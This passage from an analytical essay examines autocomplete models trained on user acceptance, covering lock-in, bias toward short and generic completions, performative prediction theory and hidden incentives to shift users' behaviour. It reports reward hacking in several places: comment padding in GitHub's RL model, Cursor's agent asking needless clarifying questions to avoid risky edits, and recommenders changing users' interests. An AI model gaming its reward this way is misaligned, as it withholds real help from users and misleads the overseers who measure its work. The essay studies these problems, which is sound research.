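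Evidence from programming languages is harder to interpret because the languages differ in quality. In August 2025, TypeScript became the most-used language on GitHub, ahead of Python and JavaScript. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* attributes the change partly to a "convenience loop", in which developers return to technologies that AI makes easy. InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* (2026) reports that TypeScript grew 66% in a year and adds that greater use creates more training data.

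GitHub also gives an explanation based on TypeScript's merits. Programmers can declare what kind of value a variable holds, which rules out many mistakes and makes AI suggestions more reliable. If this were the only cause, developers would move to TypeScript whichever language had started ahead. But in GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development*, the company's Idan Gazit says that models are better at TypeScript than at Haskell, which also has strict types, because they were trained on far more TypeScript. That advantage reinforces itself. The two explanations can't be separated using GitHub's figures, and the company has an interest in presenting AI as the cause because it sells Copilot.

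*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) supports one step of the loop. In its tests, models generated working code more often in mainstream languages and frameworks than in niche ones. The tests did not measure whether developers changed languages as a result.

There is less evidence of narrowing in finished software. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by AI agents and found that the agents used a diverse range of libraries, but only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency. The diversity may therefore partly reflect what human programmers had already chosen for each project, and agents that keep to those choices could help preserve them.

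*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. Functions became less similar in the Java projects, and similarity did not change significantly in the Python ones. But the study compared functions within each project, so it could have missed a change if every project had adopted the same library or naming style.

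Outside code, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in people's messages to ChatGPT after the release of new GPT versions trained on newer human data. This fits a loop in which models reinforce what people already say. But a new version can also attract different users or encourage different tasks, and either could narrow the range of messages without changing what any individual thinks.

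## Why does training for acceptance favour short and generic completions?

Training for acceptance favours short and generic completions because a short completion has fewer places to go wrong and a generic one suits more people. Unlike lock-in, which can preserve whichever option starts ahead, this bias does not depend on the starting point.

### The arithmetic of length

Suppose a model has generated five lines of code. Each line is right with probability 0.8 if the lines before it are right, and the user accepts a suggestion only if every line in it is right. The editor can show all five lines or only the first few. With Cursor's illustrative payoffs, the expected reward is the chance of acceptance minus 0.25.

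| Lines shown | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward | Expected accepted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.26 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.16 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.08 | 1.64 |

Suppose each line of a completion is right with probability $q$, independently of the others, and users accept the completion only if every line is right. They accept $k$ lines with probability $q^k$, which is always highest for a single line, so training for acceptance rewards single lines most. The expected number of accepted lines, $kq^k$, peaks near $k=-1/\ln q$. This length grows with the model's accuracy, from between four and five lines when $q$ is 0.8 to between 19 and 20 when $q$ is 0.95. At $q=0.8$, showing four or five lines would put about twice as much code into the file on average as showing one. The incentive to shorten completions is weak when each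 line is almost certain to be right, since at $q=0.99$ users would still accept five lines 95% of the time.

The assumption that one mistake spoils the whole suggestion is roughly correct. *When Neural Code Completion Models Size up the Situation* (2024) describes a test in which a model continued after a wrong token. Annotators judged 4.2% of those completions acceptable, compared with 46.7% in a control group. The assumption is less accurate for editors that let people accept a suggestion word by word.

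An editor can also offer the next line as soon as the user accepts the first. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 that splitting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other would probably produce two acceptances instead of one, with little or no extra benefit to the user. In the five-line example, offering the lines one at a time until the first mistake earns a total expected reward of 1.85, compared with 0.08 for offering the whole block at once.

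Users may still be better off with the separate lines. They keep 2.7 lines on average instead of 1.6, because a mistake in the fourth line no longer makes them lose the first three. But they have to react to 3.4 suggestions instead of one. If each reaction takes more effort than typing about 0.45 of a line, the block is better for them (ignoring extra reading time), but the reward still favours splitting.

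### Ranking pieces of a correct program

Mozannar and colleagues tested using predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. They trained a predictor on their Copilot log, using only the code before the cursor and the suggestion. They applied it to the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, whose correct solutions have a median of seven lines. The candidates for each problem were the first token of the solution, the first two tokens, and so on up to the whole solution. No candidate contained a mistake, so a good ranking would nearly always have put the complete solution first.

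When the prompt already included one to three lines of the solution, the predictor's top choice lay in the first fifth of the possible lengths for more than 60 problems, compared with about 33 expected by chance. For at least 40 problems, the top choice was the first token alone. When the prompt contained only the problem description, the chosen lengths were spread almost evenly and did not differ significantly from a uniform distribution ($p=0.53$). That is still a poor result, because the predictor did not favour finished solutions either.

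Mozannar and colleagues point out that the predictor was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have tended to be short. It also used embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text), which may have introduced biases that a fine-tuned language model would not have. Single tokens were probably rare in the log, so their scores may have been mostly extrapolation. The experiment is good evidence that ranking by predicted acceptance can select useless suggestions, but no programmer saw the fragments, so it is weak evidence about what programmers would accept.

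### GitHub's change of metric

GitHub initially tuned Copilot for acceptance rate, which risked this bias towards short suggestions, and developers complained that the result did not meet their needs. GitHub therefore added other targets, including the number of suggested characters that developers kept. It reported that its next completion model increased retained characters by 20% and acceptance by 12%. If both gains are per suggestion shown, developers kept about 7% more text from each accepted suggestion on average.

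JetBrains' filter raised the acceptance rate but reduced the share of completed code, and changing the model can do the reverse. Pavlichenko and colleagues compared JetBrains' cloud model with its much smaller local one. Among Go programmers, the cloud model had a lower acceptance rate (0.38 against 0.42), but completion tools produced more of the code in the editor (46% against 37%). In PHP, the cloud model's acceptance rate was also slightly lower (0.31 against 0.32), while the share of completed code was higher (45% against 31%).

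When GitHub then used reinforcement learning, an early version of the new model instead wrote overlong completions with too many comments, and GitHub had to add penalties for unnecessary commentary. The reward was meant to cover the code's quality, relevance and helpfulness, and GitHub has not explained which part of it the comments increased. But a model can easily lengthen a completion with comments, because they do not affect whether the program runs.

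*Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) identifies another cause of overlong completions. The model was supposed to complete one line but often wrote several. When the first line was correct, training credited its reward to all the tokens that followed, including the superfluous ones. The remedy was a strict length reward, which confined the credit to the correct line. Reinforcement learning therefore does not inherently favour short code, and whether completions become too short or too long depends on what is rewarded.

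### Why safe phrases win

Genericness is a separate problem from shortness, because a generic completion can be as long as a specific one. Suppose four specific replies to an email are equally common, each right for a quarter of users, and 40% of users would accept "Sounds good". If the model cannot tell which specific reply a user wants, its best guess has a 25% chance of acceptance and an expected reward of zero, while "Sounds good" has an expected reward of 0.15. But if the right specific reply is worth 1 to the user and the generic one only 0.4, the specific guess is worth more on average, at 0.25 against 0.16. Training on acceptances misses this difference because the log records the same keypress for both replies.

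The model's uncertainty creates this bias. If the model could identify the right specific reply more than 40% of the time, maximising acceptance would favour that reply. Generic text should therefore be most common where the context contains little information about what the person wants.

Google met the problem before anyone trained on acceptances. Its Smart Reply feature, launched in 2015, offered three short answers to an email. According to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), an early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything. The model had learned to predict likely replies from real emails, and when it was unsure it fell back on phrases that were common everywhere. The engineers corrected this by dividing a reply's likelihood after the particular message by a measure of its likelihood in general:

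$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{P(r \mid \text{message})}{P(r)}$$

Dividing a reply's probability after this message by its overall probability gives "Thanks" a score of 1.25 (5% divided by 4%) and "I can do Tuesday" a score of 200 (2% divided by 0.01%). *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a light version of this correction. For an email asking whether someone could join a meeting, it removed "Yes!" from the ten highest-scoring replies. The model also strongly favoured positive answers, so when the top candidates included a positive reply but no negative one, the system made the third suggestion negative.

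Acceptance data can also stop a model from suggesting a generic reply. Google's product announcement *Computer, respond to this email* reports that feedback from employees who tested the feature got rid of the suggestion "I love you", which was common in emails but unwelcome at work. Training on acceptances selects phrases that people will tolerate in many situations, which need not be the phrases they write most often.

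The participants interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) readily accepted suggestions they only loosely agreed with. Many treated them as templates to edit, and one described suggestions as "more like a default". Human raters show a related bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which annotators preferred responses to which an untuned language model assigned higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. A reward model that predicted the annotators' choices perfectly would reproduce that preference, and more data would not remove it. But the paper's own experiments show that fine-tuning on examples can make a model's output less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and the dataset.

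The closest recent parallel to autocomplete is a model that plays chords in real time under a musician's melody, which Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. When rewarded for harmony with the melody, the model learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. The reward came from other models rather than musicians' reactions, so this is evidence about safe choices in general, not acceptance in particular.

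### When the bias compounds

If a company uses predicted acceptance only to rank a fixed model's candidates, it introduces the bias toward short and generic completions once. The model still generates long and specific completions, and the company can show them again by changing the ranking. Fine-tuning the model once on accepted text also has a limited effect. Repeated fine-tuning can compound the bias, because each model learns from the completions that users accepted from the previous model.

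Suppose a model offers a five-line block 90% of the time and only its first line 10% of the time. Users accept the single line 80% of the time and the block 33% of the time, so each round of retraining on accepted suggestions multiplies the odds of a single-line suggestion by 2.44. The single line's share of suggestions rises from 10% to 21%, 40% and 62% in the first three rounds, and reaches 91% after five. In the limit, the model offers only single lines. That model is performatively stable because its log contains no accepted blocks, so a successor trained on the log could not learn to write them.

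Ferbach and colleagues relate this process to ordinary preference training, which maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the starting model $p_0$. The solution is proportional to $p_0(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$. When users choose from many candidates, $t$ rounds of retraining on their choices give a distribution proportional to $p_0(x)e^{t\,r(x)}$, which is the same formula with $\beta=1/t$. Ten rounds of retraining are therefore equivalent to one round of preference training with $\beta=1/10$, a tenth of the penalty that corresponds to a single round. By the same reasoning, when a company does use a penalty, the bias stays bounded if departures are always measured from the original model but accumulates if they are measured from the latest release.

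A constant supply of independent text also limits the shift toward short completions. If half of each training set in the example comes from a fixed source in which 10% of completions are single lines, the share of single lines settles at 31% instead of approaching 100%.

A model trained directly on a reward for acceptance can reach the degenerate point without repeated releases. If single-line completions receive the highest reward, enough training will bring the model to that point even if users never change their behaviour, unless a penalty or a limit on the model's capacity prevents it.

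*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed such a loop for a simulated year. Each day a small language model shopped in a simulated online store, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own attempts with the help of the simulated user's comments, its average score rose from about 15 out of 100 to 52 in the first week, was back at its starting level after two weeks, and ended the year at 5. When acceptance depended on the true outcome instead, the score was 64 after two weeks and 61 after a year.

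Polite reactions caused a faster collapse in another experiment, where a separate model read the users' comments and mistook "thank you so much for trying" for approval. Three of five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to scores of 3 or below, and never recovered. The models that collapsed in these experiments had mostly stopped buying anything. An acceptance log can contain similar errors, for instance when someone presses Tab and then deletes most of the text, but a large company's log would depend less on a few examples.

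### Remedies, and how a model can game them

One way to counter short suggestions is to reward accepted lines or characters. Cursor's production reward for Tab, for example, takes size into account. In the five-line example, rewarding accepted lines would favour blocks of four or five lines, but it would favour padding even more. Suppose a model writes one real line and adds four comments, each with a 95% chance of not putting the user off. Users then accept the suggestion 65% of the time, which gives an average of 3.3 accepted lines, twice as many as five lines of real code would give.

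*R-U-SURE?* (2023) cuts a suggestion at the point with the highest expected usefulness across several versions of what the user may be trying to write, so it doesn't reward length for its own sake. The method needs no acceptances, so users' keypresses don't bias it, but it does need a good measure of usefulness and realistic guesses about the user's intentions. If those guesses came from a model that retraining had already narrowed, they would be too similar and make the method overconfident.

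A retention measure gives no credit for text that users accept and then delete. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) calls plain acceptance misleading because it counts such text, and defines a "strong acceptance" as one where the user changes less than half of the suggestion. By that measure, users accepted 49.1% of suggestions. The correction can be large, since in the Copilot data of Ziegler and colleagues the average user left 64% of accepted completions unchanged for 30 seconds and 46% for ten minutes.

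But a retention rate has the same bias towards brevity as an acceptance rate, since a short and obvious line is the least likely to need editing. Counting retained characters corrects for that, but harmless comments may survive because nobody bothers to delete them. Retention also undervalues a rough draft that the user rewrites. This may be why, in the same data, users' ratings of their own productivity correlated at 0.24 with their acceptance rate but only 0.06 with the share of accepted text unchanged after 30 seconds. These correlations compare users of one fixed model, so they do not show that training for acceptance would make anyone more productive.

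A grader can judge the text without waiting for a user's reaction, and JetBrains used one to improve its completions. Pavlichenko and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model still wrote verbose code and sometimes filled an empty method with a generic placeholder. Training it on a grader's preferences brought the length of its completions closer to that of the real code and raised the share of exact matches from 30% to 43%. But graders have their own biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) summarises evidence that language models favour longer answers and text that they can easily predict, so training on a grader's preferences might make completions longer but also more generic.

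Rewarding variety is one way to address generic completions. Smart Reply never showed two answers with the same meaning, and Kannan and colleagues report that users clicked on about 7.5% fewer suggestions when Google switched off the system's diversity rules. Variety helped acceptance because Smart Reply showed three suggestions at once. Ghost text shows only one, so a model that maximises acceptance has no such reason to vary what it offers. If randomness is rewarded, a model could produce odd or incoherent text to get the reward. Smart Reply's formula has a similar weakness, because a very rare phrase can score highly even when its probability is tiny.

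Wu and colleagues trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell the first model's chords from real ones, and gave the first model an extra reward for chords that looked real. Repetitive chords lost this reward because they were easy to detect, while realistic chords that ignored the melody lost the reward for harmony. The discriminator restored variety after a penalty for departing from a reference model had proved insufficient. In a trial with 12 expert musicians, it also increased their sense of control. To use this method, an autocomplete company would need examples of text written without its model. If it used recent text from its own users, who write more predictably when they see suggestions, the discriminator would learn to classify text influenced by the model as real.

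A model can also game a reward by avoiding actions that put it at risk. Jackson and colleagues described an example in Cursor's account of training its Composer agent, published on 26 March 2026. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Questions are sometimes the right response, but the reward never penalised asking too many. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if the engineers had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. The equivalent for a suggestion model would be to offer one safe word, or nothing, wherever a longer suggestion might fail.

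Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulated benchmark, because people trying to finish a task notice when the model stops helping, and their reactions reveal the problem. This argument depends on the company measuring something that reflects users' dissatisfaction. In Cursor's test of the resulting Composer, the rate at which its edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-ups from users fell by 3.13%. But users have little reason to delete a dull but harmless completion or complain about it, so neither measure would be likely to detect that a model had become generic.

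## Is a stable model also the best one, and best for whom?

A model that has become generic can still be stable. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far a stable model can be from the performatively optimal one. If the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex and changes by at most $L_z$ per unit change in the data, then

$$\lVert\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\rVert \;\le\; \frac{2L_z\,\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

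To see why, let $d$ be the distance between the two models. The stable model has the lowest loss on the data it induces, so by strong convexity, the optimal model's loss on that data is higher by at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2$. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most $\varepsilon d$, which can lower its loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon d$. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so $L_z\varepsilon d \ge \tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2$, which gives the bound $d \le 2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$.

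In the email example, $L_z=1$, $\gamma=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, so the stable model and the best one can be at most 0.2 apart. They are actually 0.083 apart. Since $\theta$ can range from −0.5 to 0.5, the bound shows that when people respond weakly to the model, the stable model cannot be at the opposite end of that range from the best one.

### When the stable model is the worst one

With stronger feedback, the bound can be uninformative. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove this with the loss $-\theta z+\tfrac12\theta^2$. Let $\theta$ lie between −1 and 1, and suppose people's behaviour $z$ always equals $0.7\theta$. Here $L$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so the 2020 convergence theorem applies. Each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.7, so $\theta$ converges to zero. But the performative risk is $-0.2\theta^2$, which is highest at zero, so retraining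 converges to the worst model in the range. The bound places the best model within 1.4 of zero, which excludes no model in the range.

This loss is convex when the data are fixed. When the data move with the model, however, the term $-\theta z$ becomes $-0.7\theta^2$, which outweighs $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and makes the performative risk non-convex. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex if $\varepsilon$ is at most $\gamma/2L$, half the threshold for retraining to converge, and the data satisfy mixture dominance. This condition means that the data induced by an average of two models never give a higher loss than a mixture of the data each model induces.

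The email example crosses this threshold when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.6$ and 60% of messages to outsiders end in "Kind regards" when the model is neutral. Retraining settles at a prediction of 75%, which matches the share of writers who then use the phrase, and the loss is 0.1875. The optimal model predicts 100%. Although only 90% of writers then use the phrase, the loss falls to 0.10 because their choices are easier to predict.

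### Searching for the optimum

A company that wants the optimal model has to learn how people would respond to models it has not yet released. The two-stage method of Miller and colleagues assumes that parameters $\theta$ shift everyone's data by $\mu\theta$, where $\mu$ is an unknown matrix. The company first deploys many random models and estimates $\mu$ by linear regression. It then sets all the parameters to zero, records how people behave without the model's influence, and calculates the optimum from this record and the estimate of $\mu$. In a simulated lending market, this took a few thousand samples, while a search that only compared losses had not converged after a million. The simulated borrowers responded linearly, as the method assumes, which favoured it. A language model with random parameters would produce gibberish, so an autocomplete company could use the method only for a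 few settings, such as the weights of a display filter.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, avoid random models by learning from the company's ordinary releases. Their method, performative gradient descent, divides recent changes in the data by recent changes in the parameters to estimate the part of the gradient that retraining omits. In one of their examples, ordinary gradient steps lead to a stable point at twice the optimal value. Like their method for gradual reactions, performative gradient descent requires a formula for the data's distribution and at least one past release per model parameter.

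*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) treats the choice of model as a bandit problem, in which a learner has to try options to discover their value. Its method doesn't require the risk to be convex. After deploying model $\theta$, the company can calculate any other model's loss on the resulting data, and that model's performative risk differs from this loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon$ times the distance between the two models. In the email example with $\varepsilon=0.2$, deploying the neutral model shows that some model has a risk of at most 0.24 and that every model leaning towards "Thanks" for outsiders has a risk above 0.25. The company can therefore rule out all the models that lean this way without deploying them.

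This requires knowing $\varepsilon$ or an upper limit on it, and the company still has to try the models it cannot rule out. After $T$ deployments, the guaranteed limit on the gap from the optimum is proportional to $T^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ measures how many dimensions the near-optimal models span. If $d$ is 10, halving that limit takes about 4,000 times as many deployments.

Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, accept that any formula for people's behaviour will be somewhat wrong. In their method, the company deploys varied models, fits a simple formula to people's responses, and uses it to calculate which model is best. One formula they consider resembles autocomplete, where a share $\beta$ of people do what the model predicts and the rest behave as they did before it existed. The resulting model's performative risk exceeds the minimum by at most twice the sum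 of two errors, one from the formula's shape and one from limited data. More data reduces only the second. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the method to several competing models, where the same two errors arise.

An inaccurate formula can produce a worse model than plain retraining. If a company in the email example estimated the influence as 0.3 instead of 0.2, it would choose a model with $\theta=0.5$, whose loss is 0.200. The stable model's loss is 0.1875 and the true optimum's is 0.183. Experimenting on users could have reduced the loss by at most 0.004 from the stable model's, but the wrong estimate increases it by three times that amount.

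### Three yardsticks

Even a perfect search would only find the model with the lowest loss. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) examines how using that model changes people's behaviour. In the paper's version of the problem, the model's influence replaces part of people's own leaning, so if 70% of people prefer an option, retraining can leave that share at 70%. When the influence has a weight of 0.5, the lowest-loss model predicts the option with certainty and raises its share to 85%. But when people react against predictions, a single round of ordinary retraining moves their behaviour further than the lowest-loss model does.

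We can judge an autocomplete model by its predictive loss, by how close people's writing stays to what they would have written unaided, or by its practical benefit, such as time saved or code that works. The naming conventions from the S-curve example show how far these measures can diverge. Unaided, 60% of programmers choose convention A, and at $\lambda=0.9$ the loop has three fixed points. Suppose each name following convention B saves later readers ten seconds, perhaps because it states the unit of measurement.

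| Share using A at the fixed point | Squared error | Distance from unaided share | Readers' time saved per 1,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.06 | 54 points | 156 minutes |
| 49% | 0.25 | 11 points | 85 minutes |
| 96% | 0.04 | 36 points | 7 minutes |

Which of the three points is best depends on the measure. Predictive loss and closeness to unaided writing are both best at 96%, while benefit is greatest at 6%. The middle point is a tipping point where a real loop would not stay, so the choice is between these two. The model's probabilities are correct at all three points, so better calibration would not help the company choose.

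The company could also reduce the share of code that follows suggestions to $\lambda=0.4$, and the loop would then settle at 70%. Programmers would write more as they do unaided than at the 96% point, and readers would save 51 minutes instead of 7. But the squared error would be 0.21, about five times as high, so an engineer who looked only at the loss would conclude that the product had become worse.

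Code closer to what people write unaided is not always better, since people working alone make mistakes and use outdated libraries. In this example, the 6% point saves readers more than twice as much time as unaided naming would. Suggestions can teach people better practice, and a company that treated every departure from unaided writing as harm would prevent that. But somebody has to establish that B is better, and they cannot do so from the acceptance log because it does not record how long the next reader took.

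Adding a measure of benefit to the loss may have no effect on retraining. Miller and colleagues consider a penalty that depends only on the data people produce. During retraining the data are fixed, so the penalty is the same for every candidate model and the stable points do not move. In the email example, suppose the penalty is ten times the squared change in the share of writers using "Kind regards". This moves the optimal model from 0.333 to 0.2, but retraining still settles at 0.25. Policy gradient training does respond to a reward for each suggestion's benefit, but not to benefit or harm that arises later through changed habits.

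*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) proves that a single predictor can contain enough information to derive the best decision rule for each of many competing objectives. Such a predictor would let the company postpone choosing an objective, though it would still have to choose one before it acts. The result covers only outcome performativity, which autocomplete does not fit well.

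### Acceptance and measured benefit

Companies use acceptance partly because benefit is hard to measure directly. The best-known support for this practice is a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues, who matched 2,047 survey responses to Copilot usage. They averaged each person's answers to 12 statements about productivity and compared the average with dozens of usage measures. Acceptance rate was the best single predictor of that average, ahead of every measure of whether accepted text persisted.

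Acceptance rate has a correlation of 0.24 with perceived productivity, so it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. De Moor and colleagues overstate the correlation by citing it as strong. Ziegler and colleagues themselves recommend acceptance rate only for coarse monitoring.

The tool may also partly shape how productive its users feel. Someone who presses Tab all day sees code appear quickly and may not notice the time spent checking it. Ziegler and colleagues mention an earlier Copilot study with 25 participants, in which survey answers did not correlate significantly with how long tasks took. *AIDev* (2026) notes that controlled studies frequently find that perceived productivity improves even when speed or success does not uniformly improve. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), respondents who accepted more lines at a time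 tended to report higher productivity, but the survey could not establish how much of that code they later rewrote.

*The RealHumanEval* (2024) compared acceptance rates with measured coding time for several models. Programmers spent less time coding with the larger CodeLlama model than with the smaller one, yet they accepted 5% of its suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's. A company choosing by acceptance rate would have picked the smaller model, even though programmers took longer with it. The difference in acceptance could be due to chance ($p=0.19$), so this example illustrates how the two measures can disagree but doesn't prove that they usually do.

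Some companies treat acceptance as evidence of quality. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) interprets a steady acceptance rate of 35–38% during rapid growth in use as a sign of stable code quality. The rate could also have stayed steady if quality had fallen while users became less careful.

Experiments that measure outcomes directly give mixed results. *Vibe Coding* (2026) traces the widely quoted figure of 55% faster work to a single exercise in which 95 developers built a web server. Later field experiments at three organisations found an effect roughly half as large, with the biggest gains among less experienced developers. Those developers may have gained more because suggestions taught them good practice, or merely because suggestions saved them from looking things up. In a study by the evaluator METR, experienced developers working on familiar projects took longer with AI, which *AI-driven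 Software Development* (2026) attributes partly to reviewing and correcting suggestions. Tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold. None of these experiments trained a model on acceptances and then measured whether its users became better off.

### Changing people and learning from them

A model that benefits people by changing what they write also makes it harder to learn what they would otherwise have written. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study this trade-off for a company that trains on a sample of users and then releases the model to everyone. If $m$ of the $n$ people in the sample change their behaviour in response to predictions, the possible error on the wider population grows with $m/n$. A larger sample does not remove this part of the error if the same fraction react. In the worst case, people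 in the sample do what the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite, so the sample makes the model look much better than it is.

They illustrate the result with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816, or 3%, changed at least one recorded characteristic within 14 days. With 95% confidence, a model retrained on those records would have a log loss at most 0.3 higher on the whole population than on the sample. The reactions of the 3% account for 0.29 of that, and sampling error for 0.01. This is a weak guarantee, since always predicting 50% has a log loss of 0.69, but it is a worst-case limit and the actual difference could be far smaller.

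In a second illustration, the researchers simulated a job centre that trained between 1% and 50% of job seekers, and assumed that everyone it trained found work. The more people the programme helped, the weaker the guarantee became. An autocomplete company would have the same problem if its suggestions improved people's code, since each improvement would leave it with less evidence of how people code without suggestions.

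When we don't know how people respond to the model, the first model has the tightest guarantee because it was trained before anyone reacted. Later samples help estimate how many people react, and Rodemann and colleagues recommend combining the two. For autocomplete, this would mean keeping text from before the first release as well as the later logs. Old text becomes less useful as languages and libraries change, so the company would need to keep withholding suggestions from some users to collect new text written without them.

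## Does training reward a model for making users more accepting?

A suggestion model can make users more willing to press Tab even if no one trained it to do so. If its suggestions are usually right, users may check them less and accept more of them, good and bad. This is a case of auto-induced distributional shift, in which a model's behaviour changes the data it receives. Training encourages the shift only if more accepting users would raise the model's score and the training procedure can favour a model for having made users more accepting.

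Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term and described these conditions as properties of incentives. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the model's performance. It is revealed if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A revealed incentive may still have no effect, for example if there is too little data to learn the behaviour. If a company scores a model by its acceptances, an incentive to make users more accepting is present, but whether it is revealed depends on how the company trains and chooses its models.

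The shift isn't necessarily harmful. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm that makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts. Autocomplete users may accept more suggestions because they have learned where the tool is reliable or because they have stopped reading the suggestions, and the acceptance log records the same keypress in both cases.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

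Krueger and colleagues built two tests in which a model can improve its later results by doing worse now. The algorithms are meant to optimise only the current round, so they pass if they ignore the later benefit.

In the first test, the model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest average loss in any single round. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other has no variance in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 every time adds about 0.25 to the average loss on one number and removes a loss of 1 on the other, so the average total falls from 2 to about 1.25.

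The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The algorithm is meant to count only the current reward, so it passes by defecting. Cooperating counts as a failure because the agent gives up reward now to improve its later circumstances, as a suggestion model would if it gave up some acceptances to build users' habit of accepting.

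Ordinary gradient descent passed the prediction test, and a simple policy gradient method almost always passed the dilemma. Each update used only the current round's result, so it did not reward later benefits.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, while randomly varying settings such as the learning rate. The models often failed both tests when populations were large and the intervals between replacements were short. Each model still learned only from the current round, but the replacement step acted as an outer loop that compared models whose circumstances reflected their own past behaviour.

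This happened even when replacement followed every round. Suppose all five agents in a population cooperate and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it. In the next round the first defector earns −0.5 because its previous move was a defection, and the copy soon earns −0.5 too. The remaining cooperators still earn 0, and within a few rounds their copies replace both defectors.

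Krueger and colleagues separated two explanations for how training can reveal the incentive. The first is a longer time horizon. When they replaced the population method with an outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. The second is a correlation between past and present actions, which they tested using Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each action, without an outer loop. Agents usually repeated their previous move, so cooperation tended to occur in the better circumstances that earlier cooperation had created. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents kept cooperating most of the time. Those runs began from conditions chosen to make failure possible, and without those conditions the agents always learned to defect.

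### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click, and its prediction determined the top article. They assumed that users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them, and that those who liked the top article became more likely to return.

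User interests shifted even under ordinary training, because the simulation's rules guaranteed it. Adding population-based training, which selected among 20 recommenders for accuracy every ten steps, made interests drift faster and further. It also changed the mix of users faster, and one type of user usually dominated after a few hundred steps. Higher accuracy did not fully explain these changes, because among recommenders more than 60% accurate, those from population-based training caused more shift than ordinary ones of equal accuracy. Below 60% they caused less, so only fairly capable models seem to have exploited the incentive.

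### What a one-step acceptance reward can favour

Rewarding each accepted suggestion resembles the setting in which ordinary algorithms passed the test. A suggestion gets no credit for next week's acceptances, so the incentive to make users more accepting is present but hidden. RLinf's coding loop uses this kind of reward. In Cursor's production reward, Jackson and colleagues also count the chance to show further suggestions, but a chain of edits presumably lasts seconds or minutes, while habits take much longer to form.

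Pooling logs from several models can reveal the incentive to make users more accepting, because the kind of suggestion a model shows can correlate with how accepting its users have become. Suppose 90% of one model's suggestions are short, and its users have come to accept 35% of all suggestions. Only 10% of a second model's suggestions are short, and its users accept 25% of all suggestions. Neither group prefers short suggestions. But with equal amounts of data from each model, the pooled log shows an acceptance rate of 34% for short suggestions and 26% for long ones. A predictor trained on this log would favour short suggestions because of the habits the first model's users had formed. Comparing suggestions only within each model's group of users would remove the error.

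### Choosing candidates by live acceptance

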